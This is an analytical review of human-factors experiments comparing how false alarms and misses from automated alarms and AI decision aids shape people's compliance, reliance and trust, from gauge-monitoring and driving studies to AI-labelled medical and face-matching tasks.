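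Both aids were also only 60% accurate, which is too inaccurate to be worth using. Wickens and Dixon reviewed experiments on imperfect alarms and identified an accuracy below which people would do better without the aid. Wickens and colleagues cite this threshold as about 70%, and Wickens and Colcombe cite it as about 75%. The harm from each type of error might be quite different with an aid that was right 90% of the time.

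### One kind of trust or two?

The claim that false alarms affect both responses is part of a wider dispute over whether people have a single level of trust in an aid or trust its alarms and its silence separately. On the single-trust theory, every error lowers that trust, and compliance and reliance rise and fall with it. If the two kinds of trust were fully independent, false alarms would lower only compliance and misses only reliance.

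In the 2007 study, the effects of false alarms seem to support a single level of trust, while the effects of misses seem to support two separate kinds. Psychologists call this pattern a single dissociation, and it doesn't show which theory is right. Suppose people have only one level of trust, which starts at 100 and falls to 80 after misses or 40 after false alarms. Suppose also that they respond to alarms at full speed until trust drops below 70, but check the gauge a little more with every point lost. Misses would then reduce only reliance, and false alarms would reduce both responses. Dixon and colleagues acknowledged the problem, citing a 1988 analysis by Dunn and Kirsner of how to tell whether two measures reflect separate mental processes.

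The agreement rates are stronger evidence because they show a crossover, with each group doing worse than the other on a different response. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed less often with its correct alarms (93% against 100%), while students with the miss-prone aid agreed less often with its correct silence (82% against 92%). A difference in overall trust can't easily explain this, because the less trusting group should have agreed less often with both. The eye-tracking study shows the same crossover. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm were slower to look at the gauges when it sounded, while pilots with the miss-prone alarm looked at them more when it was silent.

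The crossover in the agreement rates is based on few decisions, since the false-alarm-prone aid was silent on only 8 trials per student and the miss-prone aid sounded on only 8. The difference for silence is also barely significant, and only in a one-sided test. But it raises another problem for the claim about reliance, because students relied less on the false-alarm-prone aid's silence when judged by tracking, but less on the miss-prone aid's silence when judged by agreement.

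Later work mostly favoured two kinds of trust with some influence on each other. Dixon's *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2006) reported three experiments in which one kind of error could affect both responses, which fitted a multiple-process model. Making the errors less salient removed these spillovers. Sanchez, using a simulated farm vehicle with a collision alarm, also found that behaviour differed between the two errors, in ways that depended on whether the alarm was sounding. In 2009, Rice examined the choice between single- and multiple-process theories. According to Wiczorek and colleagues, Rice and McCarley again found in 2011 that false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance while misses lowered only reliance, and they also suggested salience as the reason.

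Wiczorek and colleagues saw a weakness in these studies. Each aid made only one kind of error, so either its alarms or its silences were always right, and people may treat a perfect signal differently from one that is usually right. Their 2012 experiment therefore used aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained one, after seeing a red or green cue. In two groups, the PPV was 90%, and the NPV was 75% for one group and 95% for the other. In the other two groups, the NPV was 90%, and the PPV was 75% for one group and 95% for the other.

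The asymmetry appeared again. Changing the NPV had no significant effect on compliance, but changing the PPV affected reliance (p = .004). When the PPV was 75%, students showed no reliance on green cues, even though those cues were right 90% of the time.

That is far from the rational benchmark. With 3s in half of the images and an NPV of 90%, rational reliance is ln 9 divided by the person's unaided d′. The average unaided d′ was between about 1.0 and 1.4 in the groups whose aids had one predictive value of 75%, so a rational student would have shown a reliance of roughly 1.6 to 2.2 with either PPV. General inaccuracy doesn't explain the asymmetry either. The aid with a PPV of 75% and the aid with an NPV of 75% were each right on about 81% of images, but only the low PPV affected the other response, reliance. The finding that a low NPV didn't affect compliance is less certain, because it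 comes from comparing two groups of 15.

This experiment also counts against a simple version of the salience explanation. Students saw a cue before every image and feedback after every trial, so they had equal opportunity to notice both kinds of error. Wiczorek and colleagues suggested that people might still pay closer attention to red cues, and that they fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm. Someone with that fear would stop relying on the absence of an alarm as soon as they had any reason to doubt the aid, even one that concerned only its alarms.

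They cite a 2010 paper by Gérard and Manzey, *Are false alarms not as bad as supposed after all?*, whose experiment fits this second idea. Even a few misses sharply reduced reliance, whereas compliance fell only after a larger drop in the PPV. Reliance therefore seems more fragile than compliance, which could explain why false alarms reduce it too, without implying that false alarms are the more harmful error.

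The studies so far mostly concern one unreliable aid at a time, but a cockpit has many aids. If a pilot lost trust in every alarm because one was unreliable, the harm would be greater than a single-alarm experiment could show. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013) studied this spread of distrust in a simulated aviation task, for both false alarms and misses.

### False alarms that drivers can understand

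Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, showed that false alarms are not interchangeable. Sixty-four drivers in a simulator each had one of three collision warning systems or none. They met 12 harmless events, such as a parked car shifting position, and five in which they had to act to avoid a collision.

One system warned only of the five dangerous events. The other two gave the same five warnings and 12 more. In one of these, the extra warnings, which Lees and Lee called "unnecessary alarms", came just before the harmless events, so drivers could see what had set them off. In the other, the extra warnings came 100 metres before or after the same events and so seemed random. By the usual definition, all the extra warnings were false alarms, so these two systems had the same PPV of 29% (5 out of 17).

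Drivers braked for 82% of the unnecessary alarms but only 35% of the random ones. That difference alone means little, because the unnecessary alarms came with something to brake for. Four later warnings of real danger allow a better comparison, because they were the same for every system. Drivers who had received random false alarms slowed down less and swerved more in response to these warnings than drivers with the accurate system. Drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than those with the accurate system. They also trusted their system more than drivers with random alarms did (3.8 against 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5).

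The cry-wolf effect therefore depends on what triggers the false alarms as well as on how often they occur. An alarm that sounds when a car edges into the lane draws the driver's attention to that car, even if it then stops. Once she understands what triggers the system, she can also judge which warnings matter. A random alarm offers neither benefit. The false alarms in the 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues gave students no such clue, so they may have done more harm than the false alarms of a well-designed aid would.

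Lees and Lee did not test a miss-prone system, so they could not tell which error was worse. Two other results suggest limits to the harm from false alarms. In dangerous events, distracted drivers with the random alarms still released the accelerator sooner than distracted drivers without a warning system. In the last event, when a parked car suddenly pulled out, no system made a significant difference to any response, though each driver met that event only once.

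### Which error is worse overall?

Later researchers often treated it as settled that false alarms from alerting systems are more of a problem than misses. A study of decision aids by Clegg, Vieane, Sebok and others, for example, stated this as background. But in the same year that Dixon and colleagues published their experiment, one of them, Wickens, reported nearly the opposite with Colcombe.

Wickens and Colcombe compared two alert thresholds with pilots who also had a tracking task. At the lower threshold, which produced four false alarms for every miss, pilots complied less with the alerts, consistent with the cry-wolf effect. But they detected conflicts more accurately, and their tracking improved. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that miss-prone systems are harmful and that designers can justifiably accept more false alarms.

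Their comparison has weaknesses too. The two thresholds were tested in separate experiments, so other differences between the groups of pilots may have contributed to the result. The alert with the higher threshold was also not really miss-prone, since it produced as many false alarms as misses.

Still, the result is compatible with the 2007 experiment. Wickens and Colcombe explain that lowering an alarm's threshold has two opposite effects on a person's other work. She can ignore the gauges or the traffic display while the alarm is silent, because it misses fewer events, but it also interrupts her more often. They describe the findings of earlier experiments on this point, including the one by Dixon and colleagues, as ambiguous.

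Whether false alarms do more harm than misses depends on how many alarms the lower threshold adds. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, the simple on/off alert sounded for 46 of 80 aircraft at the higher threshold and 58 of 80 at the lower one, an increase of about a quarter. In the 2007 experiment, the false-alarm-prone aid sounded nine times as often as the miss-prone one. A designer who moves a threshold slightly makes a change much closer to the one Wickens and Colcombe studied.

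## Is it the kind of error, or how easily people notice it?

A radiologist can check a false alarm on a mammogram by looking only at the spot the AI marked. To find a tumour the AI missed, she has to search the rest of the image, and she may still overlook it.

Users are also more likely to discover false alarms than misses, because only an alarm prompts them to check. Suppose a baggage-screening aid raises 20 false alarms and misses 20 weapons. A screener who opens every flagged bag and one in ten of the others will discover all 20 false alarms but only about 2 misses. The aid will seem to her to raise false alarms about ten times as often as it misses weapons. She may come to doubt its alarms and trust it too much when it raises none, even though she has no particular dislike of false alarms.

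When false alarms are easier to notice than misses, people correct more of them, but the false alarms also do more to change how people treat the aid afterwards. Dixon and colleagues suggested this second effect as one reason why false alarms seemed to damage both compliance and reliance in their gauge experiment. If they were right, false alarms should no longer damage both when misses are equally easy to notice.

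### Searching for a T among Ls

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, measured how often people catch each kind of error when one kind is much easier to check than the other. The researchers, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, ran five experiments with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant viewed 120 images of ten shapes on a cloudy background and judged whether one shape was a T, with a centred crossbar, or all ten were L-like, with the crossbar off-centre. Sixty per cent of the images contained a T.

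Participants in the first experiment had no aid. In the other four, blue boxes marked the Ts that a machine-learning model had supposedly found. The researchers placed the boxes themselves, so they could control how often the "model" erred and whether its errors were false positives or false negatives. They told participants that the boxes might not always be accurate, but gave them no feedback on their answers.

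Participants could spot a false alarm (a box around an L) by looking at one letter, but finding a miss (an unmarked T) could mean examining all ten. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or got fewer than 60% of the images right, leaving 37, 208, 587, 303 and 300 participants in the five experiments. The table shows how often participants gave the right answer when the model was wrong.

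| | Model right 70% of the time | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: false alarms caught | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Experiment 2: misses caught | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| Experiment 3, model made only false alarms: caught | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| Experiment 3, model made only misses: caught | 48% | 43% | 37% |

Participants caught fewer misses than false alarms at every level of accuracy. Predictive values can't explain this, because participants had more reason to doubt a missing box than a box. When the model in Experiment 3 made only misses and was right 70% of the time, more than 40% of the images without a box contained a T. When it made only false alarms, about a third of its boxes were wrong.

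Response times suggest that participants overlooked the two kinds of error for different reasons. Participants who accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who caught it, so they had probably not looked closely inside the box. When the AI missed a target, right and wrong answers took about equally long, so participants seem to have searched for an unmarked T and sometimes failed to find it.

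The averages for false alarms also combine people who checked the boxes with people who hardly ever did. Among participants whose model made only false alarms, five accepted all or most of them when the model was right 70% of the time. When it was right 90% of the time, eleven of roughly 30 did, although those eleven could have caught nearly every error by glancing at one letter.

Unaided participants in Experiment 1 found about 74% of the Ts, so people seem to search less well when a model has marked nothing. But comparing this figure directly with Experiment 3 exaggerates the harm. A participant who never searched would usually have scored below 60% in Experiment 1 and been excluded, but in Experiment 3 she could stay in the sample by copying a model that was right 70% of the time. The researchers excluded 36% of participants from Experiment 1 but only 12% from Experiment 3. Experiment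 2 gives better evidence of harm, because its participants had strong records on the website and the researchers excluded only eight of them. At the accuracy levels in the table, they still found only 52% to 67% of the Ts that the model missed.

Some people also didn't realise how often the model was wrong. When it was right half the time, participants who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of its errors, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. Most of this difference came from unmarked Ts. Overestimating the model may have made people search less, or finding few misses may have made the model seem better than it was. The groups were small, and the comparison can't separate these two explanations.

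These results are nearly the reverse of the 2007 gauge experiment, in which students were far more likely to accept a false alarm than a miss. The amount of searching probably explains much of the difference. Students in that experiment had one gauge to read whether or not the alarm sounded, so a false alarm didn't help them find where to look. They also learned after every trial whether they had responded correctly. Participants in the Sandia study had ten letters to search and got no feedback. When the models were 70% accurate, participants were right on 91% of all images with a model that made only false alarms and 83% with one that made only misses. When the models were 90% accurate, those scores were 93% and 92%.

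### Do better models or warnings help?

A more accurate model helped people overall. In Experiment 2, participants' accuracy rose from 87% when the model was right half of the time to 97% when it was right 95% of the time. Accuracy without the model was 80%. Matzen and colleagues expected people to overlook more of the model's errors as those errors became rarer, just as people overlook rare targets in other visual searches. Participants in Experiment 2 did catch significantly fewer false alarms with the 95% model than with the 50% one.

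However, that pattern did not hold up well in the later experiments. In the two Experiment 3 rows of the table, the decline was not statistically significant. In Experiment 5, participants caught fewer false alarms when the model was right 70% of the time than when it was right 80% or 90% of the time. A very accurate model also gives researchers few errors to study. In Experiment 2, each participant using the 90% model saw only four simple false alarms and four simple misses. (The remaining errors combined the two, with a box around an L and an unmarked T elsewhere.)

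Experiment 3 also suggested that noticeable errors can keep people alert. Some versions of the 90% model made both kinds of error. When false alarms made up a third of its errors, participants caught 50% of the false alarms and 26% of the misses. When false alarms made up two thirds, the rates were 89% and 44%. Only the improvement for false alarms was statistically significant, and nothing similar happened with the 70% model. If the effect is real, false alarms that make people doubt an aid may also help them catch its misses, which complicates the cry-wolf account.

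In Experiments 4 and 5, the researchers used instructions to try to direct people's attention. They told some participants that one kind of image mattered most, and warned others to watch for particular model errors. The figures below are averages over the three accuracy levels.

| Emphasis in the instructions | False alarms caught | Misses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Categorise all images correctly | 43% | 26% |
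| Images with a T matter most | 49% | 31% |
| Images without a T matter most | 57% | 42% |
| Look out for any model error | 59% | 37% |
| Look out for the model's false alarms | 47% | 29% |
| Look out for the model's misses | 43% | 31% |

Warning people about one kind of error did little to help them catch it. Participants told to look out for misses caught 31% of them, compared with 37% for people given a general warning, but the difference was not significant. People given the general warning caught significantly more of both kinds of error than those whose instructions only asked them to categorise every image correctly.

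Telling participants that images without a T mattered most raised the share of misses they caught to 42%, the highest in the table. An image with a missed T had no box, so at first it looked like one of the important images even though it contained a T, and participants spent longer searching it. The instruction seems to have worked by making people search, whereas participants warned about misses learned only that there was something to find.

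Participants received a flat two dollars and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. Baggage screeners and radiologists have much stronger reasons to check an area the aid has marked. They might accept fewer false alarms than the participants did, but they would still have to search everything the aid left unmarked.

### A miss can be obvious too

How easily people notice an error also depends on whether they already know the right answer. Wickens and Colcombe cite 2006 work by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson in which participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. Another experiment varied both the difficulty of the trials on which the aid erred and whether it missed targets or raised false alarms. The researchers found that errors on tasks people can easily do themselves undermine trust in the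 aid.

When an X-ray screening aid clears a bag in which the screener can plainly see a gun, she knows it is wrong without searching further or waiting for feedback. She may never learn that it missed a knife hidden behind a laptop. Both errors are misses, but only the obvious one gives her a reason to think less of the aid. A miss on an easy image may also seem more revealing, because an aid that misses an obvious gun looks unlikely to find a hidden knife. That inference can be wrong, since an algorithm may do badly on images that people find easy and still do well on those they find hard.

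In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg, Vieane and Sebok instead studied the first time a previously perfect aid failed. Participants ran a simulated industrial process and had to diagnose faults. A control group worked without an aid, while the others had one that recommended answers. After several trials of correct advice, the aid gave one group wrong advice and another group none.

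Earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice did not separate the type of failure from how much people expected it. In this experiment, both failures came as a surprise after a run of perfect performance. Missing advice made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

Missing advice differs somewhat from a miss by an alarm. A user can take a detector's silence to mean that all is well, but when a diagnostic aid that has always given an answer suddenly gives none, she can see that she has to work out the answer herself. Wrong advice looks just like the correct advice she has received until then, so she has an answer to act on and no obvious reason to check it.

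This result can be hard to reconcile with the alarm experiments, since explicit wrong advice is harmful in both, but false alarms are supposed to be the easier error to spot. An explicit error is noticeable only when the person can easily check the advice. Anyone who looks inside a box drawn around an L can see that the box is wrong, whereas recognizing a wrong diagnosis requires working through the evidence.

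### Making the errors equally noticeable

To test salience directly, an experiment must make both errors equally easy to notice. One way is to have the aid label every case, as Wiczorek and colleagues did.

Before 2018, researchers had found that false alarms could still lead to worse performance and less use of an aid than misses when the two errors looked equally prominent. But the difference shrank when they worded the aid's false alarms as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgments. False alarms may therefore be memorable partly because the aid displays an explicit statement that is untrue.

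In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) tried to replicate the finding with simulated baggage screening. Participants worked alone or with an aid prone to either misses or false alarms. A points system encouraged them to lean toward "yes", toward "no" or toward neither, so the researchers could test whether people prefer an aid that leans the same way. They found no such preference, and no general difference between the two errors' effects on speed or accuracy.

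The only difference was that people with the miss-prone aid were faster to say that a target was present. This is sensible, because when an aid seldom raises false alarms, its detections are more reliable.

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) also made misses and false alarms equally salient. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with help from a collision avoidance aid. Yamani (2025), one of the researchers, describes four conditions in a talk, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*. One aid was always right. The other three were right 70% of the time, but one was prone to false alarms, one was prone to misses and one leaned toward neither.

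Yamani reports that trust fell by similar amounts with the false-alarm-prone and miss-prone aids on two questionnaires, one of which measured three separate bases of trust. Trust grew during the experiment only among people with the perfect aid. But people's behaviour depended on the type of error. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid, and reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone one.

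These results count against the claim that false alarms are worse overall. If false alarms did more to lower a general trust that governs both compliance and reliance, people with the false-alarm-prone aid should have trusted and relied on their aid less than people with the miss-prone aid did. Instead, they relied on it more, and the two aids lowered trust by similar amounts. A difference in general trust therefore can't easily explain why compliance differed either. Trust did statistically account for some of the effect of errors on compliance, though not on reliance, but this may mainly reflect the contrast between the perfect aid and the imperfect ones.

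The experiment is less informative about whether false alarms also reduce reliance. Answering that requires comparing the false-alarm-prone aid with the perfect one. Suppose people relied on the perfect aid 95% of the time, the false-alarm-prone aid 85% and the miss-prone aid 70%. Reliance would be higher with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone one, as Jackson and colleagues found, but false alarms would still have lowered it by ten percentage points.

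How the researchers measured behaviour raises another problem. Yamani defines compliance as agreement with the aid when it gives a signal, and reliance as agreement when it gives none. If these rates include the aid's errors, they can differ between aids even when neither aid influences anyone. For example, two aids might each judge 100 cases, half of them dangerous, and make 30 errors, all false alarms for one aid and all misses for the other. A participant who always knows which cases are dangerous would agree with 50 of the 80 alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid, or 63%, and with all 20 alarms from the miss-prone one. Her reliance would be 100% with the false-alarm-prone aid and 63% with the miss-prone one. To rule this out, researchers can look only at responses to correct advice, as Dixon and colleagues did, or compare people's decisions with those they make unaided.

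Similar drops in trust in a sample of 68 people don't prove that the two kinds of error affect trust equally. The aid's error rate of about 30% is also unrealistically high, as Yamani acknowledges. People may encounter so many errors of either kind that the difference in how easily they notice each kind hardly matters.

### What salience does not explain

Salience is a good explanation for why people catch more false alarms than misses in visual search. It can also explain why someone who never finds an aid's misses trusts the aid too much when it raises no alarm. Both effects depend on the task and should shrink if the aid directs the user to a single gauge, if its misses are obvious, or if the user gets feedback on every case.

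False alarms tend to lower compliance and misses tend to lower reliance because of the aids' predictive values, so this pattern can be explained without differences in how easily people notice each error. Even a rational user who noticed every error would be expected to show the crossover that Jackson and colleagues found, although their measure may overstate its size.

It is harder to explain why false alarms also affect reliance, since Wiczorek and colleagues found this effect even when participants could see both errors equally well. People may fear misses more than false alarms, as those researchers suggested, or they may remember an explicit false claim better than a wrong "no". An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping both errors equally visible and varying the penalty for a miss.

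Designers can already address part of this by regularly telling users what an aid missed. This feedback would correct users' overconfidence that nothing is wrong when the aid is silent. It would not get them to respond to alarms again if most alarms were false, and it shouldn't, unless ignoring a true alarm would do enough harm to justify investigating every alarm.

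## When the AI labels every case, do people follow a wrong "yes" more than a wrong "no"?

When an AI labels every case, its wrong "yes" and wrong "no" may be equally easy to check. If people still accept one more often than the other, they must either trust one answer more or consider one mistake worse.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether a warning stops people from following an AI's mistakes and from repeating them later without the AI. In the first experiment, participants seemed to accept more false positives than false negatives, a difference the study was not designed to test. The researchers ran two more experiments, partly to find out whether that difference was real.

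### One wrong label with two meanings

Participants imagined they were clinicians looking for an invented disease called Lindsay Syndrome. They saw images of tissue made up of dark pink and light yellow cells, in proportions from 80/20 to 20/80. The researchers randomly assigned participants to learn that either a majority of dark cells or a majority of light cells meant disease. Everyone practised with feedback first, and the researchers excluded anyone who twice classified fewer than five of six samples correctly.

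Participants then classified 60 samples, ten of each proportion. The AI's recommendation, an orange "positive" or a blue "negative", appeared above each sample. The AI was simulated and was wrong on ten samples, all of the same kind. In Experiment 1, it labelled the samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones as if they were mostly dark. None of these samples appeared in the first ten trials, so that participants would not form a bad first impression of the AI. After the 60 samples, participants classified 25 more without the AI, including five with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

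Both groups saw the same kinds of image, and the AI mistook the same ones, the 40/60 samples, for mostly dark. For participants told that dark cells indicated disease, the AI labelled these samples "positive", which was a false positive, but for those told that light cells did, it labelled them "negative", a false negative.

The design also gives the AI's less reliable label the same predictive value for both types of error. Under either set of instructions, 30 of the 60 samples came from sick patients. When the AI made false positives, it labeled 40 samples "positive", 30 of them correctly, and 20 "negative", all correctly. When it made false negatives, the counts for "positive" and "negative" were swapped. The less reliable label was therefore right 75% of the time in both cases, so a rational user who minded both errors equally would have no reason to accept it more often in one case than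 in the other.

She would also accept very few wrong answers of either kind. Suppose she judges 96% of samples correctly on her own, about as well as unaided people in Experiment 3 did on the samples that the AI got wrong. The less reliable of the AI's two answers gives odds of 3 to 1 that the AI is right, while her own judgment gives odds of 24 to 1 that it is wrong. The combined odds are 8 to 1 against the AI, so she should overrule it.

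### An unexpected difference

The 175 students in Experiment 1 often accepted the AI's wrong labels. Those who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong accepted 13% of the wrong labels. Those who had read the equivalent statement that 80% were correct accepted 20%, and those who had read nothing about accuracy accepted 29%.

Vicente and Matute then compared the two sets of instructions. Participants made more errors on the mislabelled samples when the AI's mistake was a false positive than when it was a false negative (F(1,169) = 9.06, p = .003). On the later trials without the AI, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .052). The researchers had not predicted this effect, and earlier experiments with the same procedure had not shown it.

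Their explanation was that a missed disease seems worse than a false alarm. If a doctor wrongly calls a healthy patient positive, a follow-up test can correct the mistake, but a sick patient whom she calls negative may go without treatment. A doctor who thinks this way will lean toward "positive" on a borderline sample, so she will follow the AI's false positives and overrule its false negatives.

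That could be rational for a user who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, and so acts on any probability of disease above 9.1%. In the example above, a sample that looks healthy but that the AI labels "positive" has a one in nine chance (11%) of coming from a sick patient, so she should accept the label even though she thinks it is probably wrong. If the sample looks diseased and the AI labels it "negative", the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of disease, and she should overrule the AI as before.

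Colour might also have caused the difference. Dark cells may stand out more than light ones, so a sample with 40% dark cells seems to have more. Both groups saw the same images, so that alone would affect them equally, but it might matter more to people searching for dark cells than to people searching for light ones. To separate colour from the type of error, Vicente and Matute moved the AI's mistakes to the opposite samples in their next two experiments.

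| | Samples the AI labels wrongly | Dark cells mean disease | Light cells mean disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 40% dark, 60% light | False positive | False negative |
| Experiments 2 and 3 | 60% dark, 40% light | False negative | False positive |

If people accept false positives more readily, the extra errors should move from participants looking for dark cells to those looking for light ones. If one set of instructions is harder to follow, participants given those instructions should do worse every time. If the 40/60 samples were odd in some way, the difference should disappear.

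### Two attempts to confirm it

Experiment 2 had 198 participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Before collecting the data, Vicente and Matute registered their predictions that participants would accept more false positives than false negatives, and that a warning would help most with false positives. All participants read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Half also read a warning that AI can be biased or wrong.

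The table shows what participants did with the AI's labels on the samples closest to an even split.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong "positive" | 35% | 15% |
| Accepted a wrong "negative" | 24% | 19% |
| Rejected a correct "positive" | 10% | 9% |
| Rejected a correct "negative" | 2% | 3% |

Participants accepted more wrong positives than wrong negatives without a warning, as predicted, but slightly fewer with one. Over the whole experiment, the type of error had no significant effect (p = .269). The warning reduced errors overall (p = .005), but it did not work significantly better against one type than the other (p = .111).

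In exploratory comparisons, unwarned participants who received false positives made significantly more errors than either group of warned participants. But they did not make significantly more errors than unwarned participants who received false negatives, which is the comparison relevant to this question.

Even the 11-point gap among unwarned participants is much smaller than the 30-point gap in the 2007 gauge experiment, where students had a second task and a silent alarm instead of labels.

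The lower half of the table counts against the idea that people lean toward "positive" when in doubt. It covers the samples with 40% dark cells, which the AI labelled correctly in this experiment. Participants whose AI made false positives rejected a correct "positive" about one time in ten, and so missed a sick patient even though the correct label was printed above the image. Participants whose AI made false negatives hardly ever rejected a correct "negative". If people feared missing a disease, they should have done the opposite. However, Vicente and Matute did not test this difference, and a pattern found by searching a table afterwards may be due to chance.

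Signal detection theory suggests another explanation. Participants who saw false positives may have accepted more wrong labels because they were worse at telling the close samples apart, not because they found a "positive" label more believable. For unwarned participants, the rates in the table give a sensitivity (d′) on these samples of about 1.7 when the AI made false positives and 2.8 when it made false negatives. The criterion was 0.45 toward "positive" in the first group and 0.67 toward "negative" in the second. If neither group would have leaned either way without the AI, its "negative" labels influenced people at least as much as its "positive" ones.

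These figures are rough because they come from group averages, and it isn't clear why one group was worse at the task. That group also misclassified more of the 40/60 samples after the AI was gone (8% against 0% for unwarned participants). Light cells may be a less natural sign of disease than dark ones, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in Experiment 1 the participants who looked for dark cells did worse.

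Experiment 3 repeated the comparison with 243 people. Of these, 81 had the AI and a warning, 84 had only the AI, and 78 had only the warning. Participants again tended to make more errors in the false-positive version, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .060).

That p-value is hard to interpret because it covers all three groups. The 78 people without the AI never saw a wrong label, so for them "type of error" meant only which colour stood for disease. They misclassified just 4% of the samples that the AI mislabelled for the other two groups, which left little room for a difference between the two versions. Including them would therefore dilute any effect of the AI's labels, and would also mix in any effect of the instructions themselves.

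If the AI's labels caused the gap between the versions, the gap should vary among the three groups. A separate test showed no sign that it did (p = .618). This result doesn't support an effect of the labels, but it is only weak evidence against one because the unaided group made so few errors.

The results also varied between the two experiments by more than the gap in question. People who read the same warning accepted about 17% of the wrong labels in Experiment 2 and 32% in Experiment 3. Individuals also differed greatly. In Experiment 2, unwarned participants with false positives accepted 35% of the wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, so many people must have accepted nearly all of them or hardly any. With this much variation, a real difference of ten percentage points could easily go undetected in groups of about 50.

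### Did participants mind one error more?

Vicente and Matute suggest that the type of error made no clear difference because participants did not see one as worse than the other. Unlike doctors, who know what each mistake can do to a patient, the participants were not medical experts, and the disease was invented, so nobody came to harm. In Experiments 2 and 3, participants received about £1.30 for taking part, and the researchers describe no penalty for either kind of mistake.

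The researchers never measured how participants valued the two errors, so their explanation is a guess, though a reasonable one that a result from Experiment 3 supports. Samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells had no right answer, so participants who preferred false alarms to misses were free to call them "positive". The researchers counted how often participants classified these samples in the direction of the AI's earlier mistakes, which was "positive" in one version and "negative" in the other. A general lean toward "positive" would have raised the count in the false-positive version and lowered it in the other, but the two versions did not differ significantly (p = .153).

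If this explanation is right, we can learn little from the experiments about people who do mind one kind of error more than the other. The experiments do provide some evidence that the words "positive" and "negative" did not by themselves produce a clear difference when participants saw every label in full, had no second task and could check either kind of error by looking at one image. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers likewise resisted "true" and "false" about equally.

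In Experiment 3, more than 80% of participants with the AI reported noticing errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, slightly above the true 17%. Yet they accepted about a third of the wrong labels on samples that unaided people nearly always got right. The harm from wrong advice was therefore large compared with any difference between the effects of a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no".

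To test the original hypothesis, researchers would need errors that matter to participants. Vicente and Matute propose asking participants how serious they consider each error, or giving the two errors different consequences. If the hypothesis is correct, paying people more for avoiding a miss should make them accept more wrong positives, though a rational user would do the same.

### Real and synthetic faces

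Other experiments in which an AI labels every case could help answer the question, but most report only whether the advice was right or wrong.

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them photographs of real people and half generated by AI. Beside each face was a prediction of "real" or "synthetic", which participants believed came either from an AI or from other people. The researchers had made up all the predictions, and half were wrong, with 20 real faces labelled "synthetic" and 20 synthetic faces labelled "real".

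Participants agreed with 76% of the correct predictions and 43% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was about 66%, almost the same as the 67% that people in an earlier study achieved without guidance, because the wrong predictions offset the benefit of the correct ones. Believing that the predictions came from an AI rather than from people made no significant difference.

Each participant saw 20 real faces labelled "synthetic" (false positives, for someone trying to detect fakes) and 20 synthetic faces labelled "real" (misses), so the design is well suited to comparing the two errors. However, Pearson and colleagues combine the two in their results.

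They report that participants leaned toward answering "real", but their calculation doesn't support this. They counted a correct answer with correct guidance as a hit, and a wrong answer with wrong guidance as a false alarm. In both cases, the participant agreed with the guidance, whether or not it said "real". If participants did lean toward "real", they would probably have accepted more of the misses, since a wrong "real" would match what they were already inclined to say.

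With these definitions, a negative criterion means that people agreed with the guidance more often than they went against it. It doesn't measure whether they preferred to answer "real" or "synthetic". The average agreement rates support this interpretation, because 76% and 43% give a criterion of about −0.27, very close to the −0.28 that Pearson and colleagues report. Participants may still have preferred one answer, but to find out, the researchers would need to count "synthetic" answers separately for real and synthetic faces, and then compare the two kinds of wrong guidance.

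### Matching two photographs

In face matching, it is also unclear which answer is the "yes". The user judges whether two photographs show the same person, much as a border officer does with a passport. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, count a correct "match" as a hit, so a false positive means mistaking two different people for the same person. An officer looking for impostors would call that mistake a miss.

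The researchers used predictions from Facenet, a real face-recognition model that was right on about 93% of the pairs. Participants in three experiments saw a green "match" or a red "mismatch" label with each pair. When the label was wrong, their accuracy was about 19 percentage points lower in the first experiment and 29 points lower in the third. Some of that drop may reflect hard pairs rather than bad advice, since in the third experiment the model's similarity scores for the pairs it got wrong tended to be close to its cut-off.

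Kokje and colleagues do not report how often participants accepted a wrong "match" compared with a wrong "mismatch". In their second experiment, participants were less accurate when the photographs showed different people than when they showed the same person (p = .014). However, the AI had labelled 22 of the 26 different-person pairs correctly, so this result does not show how people respond to wrong advice. Earlier studies without any AI had also found that people are worse at spotting mismatches than at recognising matches.

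One indirect clue is that in the first and third experiments, participants leaned further toward "match" when the AI was wrong than when it was right. On wrongly labelled pairs, leaning toward "match" means accepting the AI's wrong matches and rejecting its wrong mismatches. So participants probably followed a wrong "match" (a miss, for an officer looking for impostors) more often than a wrong "mismatch" (a false alarm).

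But this clue is based on very few pairs. The first experiment had 14 wrongly labelled pairs, six showing different people and eight showing the same person, and the third had six of each. If two or three of the wrongly labelled pairs of different people happened to look alike, participants would have called them a match whatever the AI's label was. Simulated advice avoids this problem, because researchers can put a wrong label on any pair and show the same pair to other participants with a correct label or none.

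### When the AI confirms a person's own mistake

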